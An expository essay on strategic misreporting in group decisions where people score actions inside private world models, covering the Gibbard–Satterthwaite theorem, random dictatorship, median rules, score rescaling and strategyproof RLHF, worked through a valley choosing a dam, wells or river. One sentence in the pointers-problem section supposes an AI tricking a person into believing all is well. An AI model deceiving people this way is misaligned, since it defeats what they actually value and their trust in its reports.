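# Strategic Misreporting When People Score Shared Actions in Their Own World Models

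## Scoring shared actions from private world models

Strategic misreporting is giving a false report to a collective decision procedure to change its result. A voter does it by ranking their favourite's main rival last when that rival is really their second choice, and a department head does it by overstating what a project is worth. Researchers study it in social choice theory, which is about how a rule can turn many people's preferences into one decision, and in mechanism design, which is about how to build that rule, with payments if necessary, so that self-interested people still report honestly.

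Most of that work concerns people who want different things, but people can also disagree about what exists. A person's world model is their account of what exists, how it works and how likely things are. Its ontology is the set of things and variables it includes. For example, one villager's ontology might include an aquifer and another's the goodwill of dead ancestors, and neither may accept that what the other describes is real. If they must still choose one action together, they can usually agree on a list of possible actions, even though they can't begin by agreeing on a list of the ways the world might be.

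### Common actions, separate states

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, describes every option in terms of states and acts. A state is one way the world may turn out, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Buying a share, for example, assigns one payoff to the state in which the company thrives and another to the state in which it fails. To compare their views of the same act in this format, two people need the same list of states.

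*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) constructs states and outcomes from a person's preferences instead of assuming them. It takes only three things as given: the choices, written as simple instructions ("buy 100 shares of IBM", or the same with an "if" in front), the yes/no questions that such an "if" can test, and the person's preferences among the choices. It proves that if those preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the person always prefers the choice with the higher expected utility. The states are the person's own, and nobody else has to accept them.

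Their example is two investors in Google stock, one who uses price/earnings ratios and one who uses astrological tables. Neither understands the other's vocabulary, but they can still trade because both know what it means to buy or sell 100 shares. In a second example, two investors have identical preferences, though only one has the concept of Google being a good investment. A ranking of actions therefore doesn't reveal the ontology behind it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check a person's scores against their world model.

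The argument requires everyone to be scoring the same action, and using the same words for it doesn't guarantee that. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer. Of the people who read the results as numbers of patients surviving, 18% preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of those who read the same results as numbers dying. A group that votes on "wells" should therefore specify which wells, where and how deep. This is tedious, but probably much easier than agreeing on whether the ancestors exist.

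### Values that depend on hidden variables

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) gave a reason to doubt that it is straightforward to ask people what they value and have a competent planner work out which action serves those values. Wentworth argued that human values are functions of latent (hidden) variables, which a world model posits but nobody observes directly. For example, people care whether a stranger is happy, but they have to infer this from smiles and words. They also care about the real state of affairs, not their own estimate of it, so someone whom an AI has tricked into believing that all is well has not got what they wanted.

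Some hidden variables in a person's world model may match nothing in the environment. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to think that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as success. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the hidden variables in the person's model, if any do. An AI that uses the person's model to help them adopts its errors, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

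Scoring actions gets round part of this. Define person *i*'s action score for action *a* as

V_i(a) = Σ_x p_i(x | a) · u_i(x)

Here x runs over the possible settings of person *i*'s own variables, including hidden ones. The term p_i(x | a) is the probability that *i* gives to x if the group takes action *a*, and u_i(x) is what x is worth to *i*. Person *i* computes the whole sum inside their own world model, the only place where u_i is sure to make sense. The result is a score for an action that everyone else can score too, so no one has to translate their hidden variables into another person's model.

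*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) formalises this arrangement for an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts on behalf of several people. It models each person's view of the task as a separate decision problem with its own states, probabilities and utilities. The paper calls two such problems compatible if they have the same actions, observations and number of time steps, so that each person can evaluate any plan the agent might follow. A plan is Pareto-optimal if any plan that one person scores higher is one that someone else scores lower. Critch and Russell showed that these plans are the ones that maximise a weighted sum of the people's scores, where each score is calculated from that person's own beliefs. Critch had already stated this condition on beliefs in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

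Disagreement can make a bargain easier. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob are to share a cake that neither has seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Suppose they tell their robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. The deal works because the robot will see the colour. A bet on something nobody can observe can't be settled, so people who disagree about hidden variables can bargain over what to do but can't always bet on who is right.

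Even an honest score can be a poor guide. Wentworth considered asking people to rank an AI's actions directly, and thought it might work for ideal reasoners with accurate world models and unlimited computing power. Real people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, and their models may predict badly. Their models may also be unable to represent some actions at all, just as a premodern model could not have represented genetic engineering.

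### The dam, the wells and the river

Ana, Ben and Chen must decide how their valley will get its water. They can build a dam, dig wells or leave the river untouched. Each privately scores the three actions from 0 to 1, and the group takes the action with the highest total.

| | Dam | Wells | Untouched river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chen | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

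Ana's 0.7 comes from a single hidden variable, whether the aquifer under the valley is sound. Wells are worth 1 to her if it is and 0 if it isn't, and she puts the probability that it is sound at 0.7, so her score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. Ben's scores depend on the goodwill of the ancestors, a variable that Ana's model lacks. Chen has reasons too, but only the scores are added up. If all three report honestly, wells win by 2.1 to 2.0.

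Suppose that Ana reports 0.5 for wells and leaves her other scores unchanged. The total for wells falls to 1.9 and the dam wins, as it would with any report below 0.6. Ana's true score for the winning action rises from 0.7 to 1 and Chen's rises from 0.4 to 1, while Ben's falls from 1 to 0. The group's true total falls only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.0.

Ana's 0.5 is a misreport: a report that differs from the person's true scores, beliefs or values and is made to change the group's choice. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the rule, r_i any report that person *i* might make and r_−i the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if, for every person, every set of true scores and all possible reports,

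V_i(f(V_i, r_−i)) ≥ V_i(f(r_i, r_−i)).

The left side is the person's true score for the action chosen when they report honestly, and the right side is their true score for the action chosen when they report something else. The condition must hold whatever the others report, so one profitable lie in one situation is enough to disqualify a rule. If Chen had given wells 0.2 instead of 0.4, the dam would have won anyway and Ana would have had no reason to lie. But she does gain by lying when Chen gives wells 0.4, so adding up scores is not strategyproof. A theorem from the 1970s shows that nearly every voting rule has the same fault.

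The same definition applies to training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) let each labeler answer from either their true reward function, a numerical account of what they like, or a false one. The training method is strategyproof if answering from the true function always gives the labeler at least as good an expected result as answering from a false one. They also defined a looser standard, ε-strategyproofness, under which lying may improve the labeler's expected result by at most ε. Ana gained 0.3, so adding up scores also fails the looser test for any ε below 0.3.

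### Other ways to arrive at 0.5

Ana could have reported 0.5 without lying. She might have misread a survey of the aquifer, which would make her report an honest mistake, wrong but not meant to steer the result. Or a dry summer might have lowered the odds she gives the aquifer to even, so that 0.5 is now her true score and reporting 0.7 would be false.

People can also make mistakes and change their minds about their values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a later essay that Wentworth co-wrote, describes someone who thinks they value power even at some cost to others, but discovers when the chance comes that they are far more squeamish than they thought. The essay treats this as a correction of the person's beliefs about their values, since they would have felt squeamish all along. Ageing or having a child can change the values themselves. Which of these has happened matters little to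 the group, so long as the person reports what they now believe their values to be.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that even honest labelers answer with some randomness, choosing the better output more often than the worse one. A labeler who later reverses an answer might therefore be cheating or correcting a slip. To distinguish the two, Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as answering from a false reward function throughout, not as altering single answers.

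Ana lies because she wants the dam, but a saboteur may want only to do harm. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if they might behave in any way, including the most damaging. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) argue that protection against Byzantine participants and protection against strategic ones are separate properties, that a system needs both, and that strategic users are probably more common. A strategyproof rule removes the self-interested reason to lie, so it does little to stop someone who doesn't care about their own score. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its own strategyproof mechanisms work for rational agents but may fail against malicious ones.

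Defences against sabotage can also do harm where people honestly disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that these defences usually assume the great majority is honest and therefore discard reports that are far from the rest. In a heated political dispute, this silences minorities. In the valley, it would most likely silence Ben, who reported honestly but is the only one to give the dam 0. And if most people shade their reports, as Ana did, the assumption of an honest majority is false.

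### When a score depends on what others know

The definition of strategyproof assumes that Ana's true score stays the same whatever the others report. Economists call this assumption private values, meaning that each person's preferences depend only on their own information. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, observe that the great majority of results on strategyproof mechanisms rely on it. They also name familiar cases where it fails. Bidders for an item worth roughly the same to all of them would revise their bids if they saw each other's estimates, and members of a jury or committee each hold part of the evidence on a common question.

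The aquifer could easily be such a question. Suppose Chen has drilling records that Ana has never seen. If they show that the aquifer is sound, wells are worth 1 to Ana, the same as the dam, and she gains nothing by lying. If they show that it is cracked, wells are worth 0 to her, and she has more to gain by lying than she knew. So her best report depends on Chen's information as well as her own. If Chen treats Ana's report as evidence about the aquifer, her false 0.5 may also lower Chen's score for wells.

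If one bidder's value for a good depends even slightly on another's information, an auction that keeps bidders honest may be unable to let their reports affect their own chances of winning. Feng and Wu consider two bidders who each privately receive a signal between 0 and 1, in even steps of 1/K. The good is worth a bidder's own signal plus β times the other's, so β = 0 means private values and β = 1 means a value common to both. They require honesty to be best whatever the other bidder knows or reports. Suppose that reporting one step higher gives a bidder a better chance of winning in exchange for a higher payment. The increase in payment must be small enough to suit a bidder with the higher signal even if the other's signal is 0, but large enough to deter a bidder with the lower signal even if the other's is 1. Both conditions can hold only if β is no greater than 1/K. With signals in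 steps of a tenth, β = 0.2 is too large, so a bidder's chance of winning can't respond to their own report. If signals can take any value between 0 and 1, any β above zero is too large. This is a severe standard, and Feng and Wu note that a milder one, which averages over what the other bidder might know, leaves more room.

Disagreement about what exists may help here. If Ana has heard everything Ben has to say about the ancestors and remains unmoved, nothing else he knows about them will change her score. Critch and Russell assume something similar for all beliefs. In their model, people know one another's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. But a false report of belief would fool nobody in that model, because everyone already knows what everyone believes. Private values require only that the others' information would not change Ana's beliefs, so she can keep those beliefs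 secret. The scores in the table count as private assuming that the three have already shared whatever evidence about the aquifer they were going to share, and that each has kept their own numbers.

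## Why almost every voting rule rewards some false report

Adding up scores rewarded Ana's lie, so people in the valley might look for another way to choose an action. Most familiar rules have people rank the options instead. Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, try three of these rules on nine people choosing lunch. Four prefer salad, then pizza, then burgers; three prefer burgers, then pizza, then salad; and two prefer pizza, then burgers, then salad.

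Plurality rule picks the option with the most first places, which is salad. The two pizza lovers prefer burgers to salad, and they could make burgers win by ranking burgers first. The single transferable vote repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, so pizza goes out and burgers beat salad by five to four. If two of the salad lovers put pizza first, salad goes out instead and pizza wins, which they prefer to burgers. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and here it picks pizza. With two salad lovers, four burger lovers and three pizza lovers instead, pizza beats burgers by only 12 points to 11, and the burger lovers can make burgers win by moving pizza to the bottom of their ballots. Jean-Charles de Borda told his critics that he intended the scheme only for honest men, as quoted in Nisarg Shah's lecture slides.

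These are lies by groups, but the members of each group share one ranking. If they change their ballots one at a time, at least one change must improve the result for the person making it, so a single person can also gain by lying.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that no cleverer voting rule would avoid this. Gibbard restated the theorem precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Let f be a rule that takes n people's rankings of a finite list of actions A and picks exactly one action without using chance. Suppose people may submit any ranking in L(A), the set of all rankings of A, and at least three actions can win. Then either f rewards some misreport, so it is not strategyproof on L(A)^n, or f is dictatorial, meaning that there is one person *i* such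 that f always picks *i*'s favourite among the actions that can win.

Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that combine many rankings into one ranking for the whole group. A group often needs only the winner, as Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, but dropping the rest of the ranking doesn't help. The two results are close enough that Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, could derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a computer-checked proof.

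Each premise is weaker than it looks, or at least harder to exploit. The count of three includes only actions that can win. A rule that always chooses to build the wells is strategyproof, because no report changes the outcome. A majority vote between two actions is also strategyproof, even if the list includes a third action that can never win.

A "dictator" here is one fixed person who always gets a favourite action. Others may still have some say when several actions tie for first place on the dictator's ballot. In Gibbard's example, a serial dictatorship, a "prime henchman" chooses among the tied actions. Few groups would want this rule, although it is strategyproof.

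The theorem also requires a single winner, but real votes sometimes tie. Gibbard argued that we can't meaningfully ask whether a rule with ties is open to manipulation until we know how the group will break them. If the group breaks them by lot, the rule produces lotteries. That approach assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, but people who disagree about what exists may not. To avoid that assumption, Duggan and Schwartz proved a version of the theorem that places almost no limit on ties or on what people believe about how the group will break them.

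The theorem assumes that people may submit any ranking, but a weaker assumption is enough. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, considered only cases in which no action is unanimously preferred to another. They proved that a strategyproof rule defined on these cases alone is still dictatorial if at least three actions can win. Knowing in advance that people will disagree about every pair of actions therefore doesn't help the rule's designer avoid this result.

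### How one person ends up in charge

*Dictatorship theorems* (Zorin-Kranich, 2015) gives a short proof of the theorem. One way to prove it starts from a property called monotonicity. Suppose an action wins, and people then change their rankings without moving anything from below that action to above it. Under a strategyproof rule, the same action must still win.

To see why, suppose the dam is winning, Ana alone changes her ranking in this way, and the wells then win. If her old ranking had the wells above the dam, Ana would gain by submitting the new ranking when the old one was true. If her old ranking had the dam above the wells, so does her new one, and she would gain by submitting the old ranking when the new one was true. In both cases the rule rewards a false report. If several people change their rankings, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

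It follows that if everyone puts the same action first, that action wins, provided it can win at all. Some set of rankings makes it win, and moving it to the top of each ranking and reordering the rest puts nothing new above it, so it still wins. It also follows that the wells can't win if everyone ranks the river above them. If the wells did win, they would still win after everyone moved the river to the top, since that moves nothing past the wells. But everyone would then have put the river first, which contradicts the first result.

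DRW stands for the ranking dam, river, wells. All three people start by reporting DRW, so the dam wins. Ana, Ben and Chen then take turns lifting the wells to the top, each going from DRW to DWR to WDR. When all three have finished, the wells win. By monotonicity, the winner can change only when someone lifts the wells past the dam, and only from the dam to the wells. The person who causes this change is the pivotal voter. Who that is depends on the rule, so we suppose it is Ben.

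| Row | Ana | Ben | Chen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WDR | DWR | DRW | Dam |
| 2 | WDR | WDR | DRW | Wells |
| 3 | WRD | WDR | RDW | Wells |
| 4 | WRD | DWR | RDW | Dam |
| 5 | RWD | DRW | RDW | Dam |
| 6 | RWD | DRW | RWD | Dam |

Ben changes the winner between rows 1 and 2. In row 3 Ana and Chen each move the dam down a place. Nothing has passed the wells, so the wells still win. In row 4 Ben swaps the dam and the wells back. The river can't win, because by monotonicity it would also have won in row 3, and the wells can't win, because they would also have won in row 1, so the dam wins. In row 5 Ana and Ben lift the river above the wells, but nothing passes the dam, so the dam still wins. In row 6 Chen puts the dam last. The dam wins even then, because everyone now ranks the river above the wells, which rules out the wells, and the river would also have won in row 5 if it won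 here.

So in row 6 the dam wins even though Ana and Chen both put it last. By monotonicity, it must then win whenever Ben puts it first, whatever the others report. By the same argument, someone can force the wells and someone can force the river. Both must be Ben, since otherwise two people could force different actions at once, and only one action can win. Ben is therefore a dictator. The same argument works for more people or more actions, with longer rows.

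### Numerical scores add nothing

Rankings leave out how much more a person likes one action than another. Ana's scores show that she likes the wells nearly as much as the dam, but her ranking shows only that she prefers the dam. A strategyproof rule without payments can't use this extra information, even if people report their scores.

With Ben's and Chen's reports held fixed, the actions Ana can bring about by varying her own report form her menu. The menu depends on their reports but not on hers. Under the adding-up rule, Ben and Chen together give 1 to the dam, 1.4 to the wells and 0.2 to the river. Ana can add at most 1 to each, so she can make either the dam or the wells win, but never the river. The dam is her favourite on this menu, but her honest report made the wells win, so she gained by lying.

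A strategyproof rule has to give each person the best action on their menu when they are honest, because otherwise they could report whatever brings that action about. If M_i(r_−i) is person *i*'s menu when the others report r_−i, then

f(V_i, r_−i) = the action a in M_i(r_−i) for which V_i(a) is highest.

Ties aside, only the order of the scores matters on the right-hand side. Ana gets the same outcome from scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 as from scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. The same holds for Ben and Chen, so replacing everyone's scores, one person at a time, with others in the same order doesn't change the winner. The rule therefore depends only on rankings, and the theorem applies to it.

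Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, prove a version of this for large electorates, in which the rule must also withstand lies by coalitions. It holds even when some rankings of the candidates are ruled out. In their example, a voter who honestly rates two candidates at 8 and 7 out of 10 should report 10 and 1 to give the first the best chance of winning.

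Asking people for more than scores doesn't help either. Gibbard's theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) covers every procedure in which people submit something and the submissions determine the outcome without chance, even if they submit essays or complete descriptions of their world models. If three or more outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, then someone with some set of preferences has no submission that is best whatever the others do, and so has to guess what the others will submit.

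### Leaving some of it to chance

Some lotteries remove the reward for lying. Gibbard's 1977 paper gives three examples. In the first, the group draws one ballot at random and does whatever that person ranked first. In the second, it collects the ballots, then draws two actions at random and decides between them by majority vote. A false ranking can change the result only if the group draws a pair that the liar put in the wrong order, and then it can only hurt the liar. In the third, the group flips a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

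Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, then proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is much like them. Each is a fixed random mixture of rules, every one of which either depends on only one person's ranking or chooses between only two fixed actions.

Gibbard's proof uses the fact that, under a strategyproof rule, if Ana swaps two neighbouring actions on her ballot, only the chances of those two actions can change. Suppose that swapping the wells and the river, which she ranks second and third, also changed the dam's chance. If she badly wanted the dam and hardly cared about the other two, she would choose whichever order gave the dam the better chance, whether or not it was true. Because a swap can affect only the two actions involved, Gibbard could break any strategyproof rule into pieces that each depend on one person or on one pair of actions.

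The two-action scheme fails if the group requires that an action never be picked when everyone prefers some other action. Suppose that everyone ranks the dam first, the wells second and the river third. One time in three, the scheme draws the wells and the river, and then picks the wells even though everyone prefers the dam. With at least three actions available, the only strategyproof rules that meet the requirement are random dictatorships, which draw a person by fixed odds and pick that person's favourite. Each person *i* has a weight β_i that no report can change, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of action *a* is the sum of β_i over the people whose favourite is *a*. Under the valley's actual rankings, equal weights give the dam a two-in-three chance and the wells a one-in-three chance. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn,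 and then the rule picks the favourite they reported.

Gibbard's rules use only rankings, and this restriction matters more when chance is involved, because a person's menu can then include lotteries. Suppose Ana's menu has two items, the wells for certain or a coin flip between the dam and the river. The wells are worth 0.7 to her and the coin flip 0.5, so she should get the wells. If she gave the aquifer only a 0.4 chance of being sound, she should get the coin flip, though she would still rank the three actions the same way. A strategyproof rule can therefore depend on scores. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extended the earlier result to procedures in which people choose from any finite set of strategies. If everyone always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the procedure again works as a random mixture of parts, each either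 controlled by one person or limited to two actions.

However, Ana's two-item menu never gives her the dam for certain, even when Ben and Chen want it too. A group would probably insist on unanimity, meaning that an action everyone likes best is certain to win. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that with three or more actions, the only strategyproof rules that use numerical utilities and satisfy unanimity are random dictatorships, which again ignore the scores except to identify each person's favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) gave a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They first showed that with two people, all the probability must go to the two favourites, in fixed proportions. They then extended this to larger groups by treating two of the people as one.

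The one exception to Hylland's theorem is when people can't discern small differences in utility, so that any two actions they don't value equally differ by at least some fixed amount. Other rules are then possible, and Dutta and colleagues constructed one. They also showed that such rules approach random dictatorship as the fixed amount shrinks to zero. Rounding ballot scores to the nearest tenth wouldn't create this exception, since people's true scores could still differ by less than a tenth.

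A random dictatorship with equal odds treats everyone alike and never picks an action when everyone prefers another. But it ignores compromises that are nobody's first choice. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks. Or suppose Ana scores the dam, the wells and the river at 1, 0.7 and 0, and a neighbour scores them at 0, 0.7 and 1. Drawing one of the two as dictator gives each an expected score of 0.5, while the wells would give each 0.7. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that never misses an improvement everyone would prefer in advance must be a plain dictatorship. He called the whole class of permitted mixtures "grossly defective", which seems fair for a decision that a valley will make only once.

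### Any ranking can come from some world model

Whoever designs the rule can choose how many actions may win, whether to use chance and whether to have a dictator, but not which rankings people might have. In some problems, known facts rule out many rankings, which makes it easier to find a rule that doesn't reward false reports. For example, if the options are sums of money for Ana, everyone knows how she ranks them. When people score actions in private world models, the designer can rule out far fewer rankings.

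A person might care about only one hidden variable, whether the ancestors are content, and assign a value of 1 to a world in which they are content and 0 to a world in which they are not. This person's score for an action is then the probability that the ancestors will be content if the group takes it. Those probabilities can be any numbers from 0 to 1, in any order. Ben's scores of 0, 1 and 0.2 fit someone who is sure that a dam would anger the ancestors, sure that wells would please them, and doubtful about leaving the river as it is. With the same values but different beliefs, he could hold any of the six rankings. So a single yes/no variable that nobody can observe is enough to meet the theorem's premise in full, without anyone having unusual values.

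It also makes a false ranking hard to challenge. If Ben claimed that the ancestors want the river left alone, Ana couldn't refute him, because the variable he appeals to isn't in her ontology and no instrument measures it. A claim about the aquifer is a little easier to check, since someone can drill. But drilling would show only whether the aquifer is sound, not whether Ana was lying when she gave it even odds.

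Moreno and Walker observe that the original theorem lets every participant claim any ordering of the alternatives. If the alternatives have a natural structure, such as an order from low to high, a group might do better by requiring reports to fit it. This could work when the structure is public, as it is for the height of a dam. But Ben's ranking makes sense in terms of a structure in his own world model, which the others don't share and may not understand.

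Still, a ranking can come from a possible world model that nobody in the valley has. A single profitable lie disqualifies a rule, and that lie may involve rankings that none of the three would ever hold. If the group knew enough about each person's world model to exclude those rankings, it might find a rule that works on the rest. However, Campbell and Kelly's result shows that excluding some rankings isn't always enough.

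### Lying without seeing the other ballots

Ana gained 0.3 by lying, but only because of what Ben and Chen reported. Suppose their scores had instead added up to 0 for the dam, 1 for the wells and 1.6 for the river. If Ana is honest, the wells win by 1.7 to 1.6. If she cuts her score for the wells to 0.5, the river wins and she loses 0.7. If she considers only these two cases possible, she expects to gain by lying only if she gives the original case a probability above 0.7. Perhaps a group doesn't need a strategyproof rule, only one under which nobody expects to gain by lying, given what people actually believe about one another.

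In this weaker test, a person has a belief φ about the others' reports, and honesty must give at least as high an expected score under φ as any lie. How strict the test is depends on which beliefs it includes. A natural choice for large electorates is the set of independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) beliefs, under which every other voter's ranking is a separate random draw from the same population of rankings.

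Andrew McLennan proved that even with this relaxation, if a rule for three or more actions treats all voters alike, never picks an action when everyone prefers another, and makes honesty best under every i.i.d. belief, then it must be random dictatorship with equal odds. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) greatly weakened the second condition. They required only that, for each action, there be at least one case in which everyone ranks it first and it wins with probability at least 1 − ε. They found that the rule must still be close to random dictatorship, with each action's probability of winning differing by at most a constant times ε from its probability under random dictatorship.

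*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2018), by the same three authors, illustrates the problem. A voter in a plurality election likes *c* best, then *a*, then *b*. She believes that each of the other voters is equally likely to put *a* or *b* first. She doesn't know any actual ballot, but she is sure that *c* can't win and that *a* and *b* will be close. Voting for *a* instead of *c* therefore raises her expected utility by an amount on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

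That paper also has a positive result for coarse beliefs, meaning that people use only probabilities from an evenly spaced scale, such as tenths. In one of its rules, an action wins outright if it leads by a margin of roughly √n first places. Otherwise the group eliminates every action that trails the leader by more than that margin, recounts the ballots for those that remain, and repeats. The voter in the example no longer gains by deserting *c*, since she expects *a* and *b* to finish within the margin of each other and both remain whatever she does. When the rule can eliminate nothing more, ordinary plurality decides, but by then each voter expects the remaining actions to have equal support, so honesty is best.

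If there are enough voters for the given coarseness, a voter's expected gain from lying under this rule is exponentially small. Leung and colleagues bring it to zero by assuming that utilities are coarse as well and by running, with a tiny probability, a different rule under which every lie leaves the voter worse off. They have in mind electorates of more than 10,000. This helps in national elections, where people know little about most other voters, but not among three neighbours, who may have a fair idea of what the others will report and whose single ballots often decide the outcome.

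Two further results suggest that ignorance is weak protection against lying. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues studied rules for three alternatives that are far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners. They proved that if a randomly chosen voter submits a random false ranking, the lie succeeds with non-negligible probability. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, consider a voter who worries that too many or too few like-minded people will tell the same lie. They proved that under any non-dictatorial rule where each of three or more alternatives can win, a voter sometimes has a reason to lie and will do no worse than by being honest, however many like-minded voters join in.

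### Two actions, or actions in a line

With only two actions, a majority vote is strategyproof, because the only possible lie is to vote for the action you like less. If the valley starts with three actions and votes on which one to drop, that vote is part of the rule, and the theorem applies to the two votes together. The majority vote therefore stays strategyproof only if something other than the reports, such as a law or a budget, removes the third action.

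The other way to avoid rewarding false reports is to restrict the rankings voters can have. Dasgupta and Maskin study majority rule, which picks the action that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In the valley this is the dam, which beats both the wells and the river by two to one. Sometimes no such action exists. If 35% of voters rank three actions *x*, *y*, *z*, 33% rank them *y*, *z*, *x* and 32% rank them *z*, *x*, *y*, then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that for large electorates, majority rule is strategyproof, even against coalitions, on any domain of rankings that can't produce such a cycle.

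The best-known domain of this kind is the single-peaked one. The actions lie along a line, and each person likes actions less the further they are on either side of a favourite point, or peak. Suppose the valley has to decide how high a dam to build, from 0 metres (no dam) to 60. Ben wants 0, Chen 25 and Ana 40. The median rule asks each person for their peak and takes the middle one, 25. Ana would like a higher dam, but any claim above 25 leaves the median at 25, and any claim below 25 lowers it. Ben would like a lower dam, but he can only leave the median unchanged or raise it. Chen already has what he wants. Taking the average instead would reward a false report, because Ana could raise the result from 21.7 metres to 28.3 by claiming 60.

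A generalised median rule adds fixed imaginary votes to the real ones and takes the median of them all, which can favour one end of the line. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, covers Hervé Moulin's theorem on these rules. With two imaginary votes at 0, the valley gets the lowest dam that any of the three asked for, which might suit a group that worries about floods. Such a rule is strategyproof for the same reason as the ordinary median.

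The median rule works only if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and hidden variables can give someone more than one peak. Suppose Ben believes that the ancestors would resent an ordinary dam but would be honoured by one tall enough to carry their shrine. He scores no dam at 1, a 40-metre dam at 0.6 and a 25-metre dam at 0, so the middle height is the worst of the three for him. The median is 25 if he honestly reports his peak of 0 and 40 if he claims 40, so he does better by misreporting.

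Dasgupta and Maskin note that the rule assumes the planner knows in advance that preferences are single-peaked. They find this plausible when people choose how much of a public good to buy with a shared tax, since ordinary assumptions about spending imply single-peaked preferences. They think it less likely that anyone could know how preferences are restricted in a presidential election.

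## Exaggeration when scores are summed or bargained over

The median rule keeps people honest only if their preferences have a known shape. If the valley can't count on that, it may keep asking for scores and accept some lying. The harm then depends on how far people can exaggerate and how the rule uses the exaggerated scores.

### Scores have no common unit

Ana's scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 also describe how she would choose between gambles. She would take the wells for certain over any gamble between the dam and the river that gives the dam less than a 0.7 chance. But scores of 10, 7 and 0 describe the same choices. If V describes a person's preferences over lotteries, so does cV + k, for any positive c and any k. So we can't tell from Ana's choices whether she prefers the dam to the river more strongly than Ben prefers the wells to the dam. The sum still depends on that comparison. If Ana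 submits 10, 7 and 0 while the others keep their old scores, the dam wins by 11 to 8.4.

The obvious remedy is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them:

(V_i(a) − min V_i) / (max V_i − min V_i)

The valley's scores already have this form. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that only this rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries. The rule gives everyone's full range the same weight, which is a decision about fairness and not a measurement of how much each person has at stake. If the dam would flood Ben's house but only save Ana a walk, the rescaled scores don't reflect that difference.

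Rescaling stops anyone from multiplying their influence by ten, but it makes each person's influence depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fourth action, selling the valley to a mining company. Ana and Chen like the sale no better than the river. Ben thinks it is as far below the dam as the dam is below the wells, so his honest scores become 1 for the wells, 0.6 for the river, 0.5 for the dam and 0 for the sale. The dam now wins by 2.5 to 2.1, although nobody wants to sell. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's choice between two actions depends only on how people compare those two. Ben can restore the wells by claiming that the sale would be no worse than the dam. If he scores honestly, he loses the wells because of his strong opinion about something that won't happen.

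Another remedy is to subtract each person's average score and divide by the standard deviation of their scores, so that everyone's scores have the same variance. If everyone reports honestly, the wells still win, by 1.54 to 1.41. But Ana can now switch the result to the dam by reporting 0.64 for the wells, whereas under the first method she had to go below 0.6. Her most powerful ballot is 1 for the dam, 0.5 for the river and 0 for the wells, because with the variance fixed, the gap between the dam and the wells is largest when the river is halfway between them. She therefore has a reason to lie about the river as well, even if she is sure that it will lose.

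### Summing turns into approval voting

Under either method, Ana can still move her middling score. In a large electorate she would usually want to move it all the way. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, assume that a voter's chance of changing the winner from action j to action i is proportional to the difference in points she gives them, b_i − b_j, and to the probability p_ij that the two are tied for first place. Her expected gain from a ballot is then

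Σ p_ij · (b_i − b_j) · (V(i) − V(j)),

summed over all pairs of actions. Each b_i enters this sum only as a multiple of a fixed number. If the number is positive, she should give the action as many points as the scale allows, and if it is negative, none.

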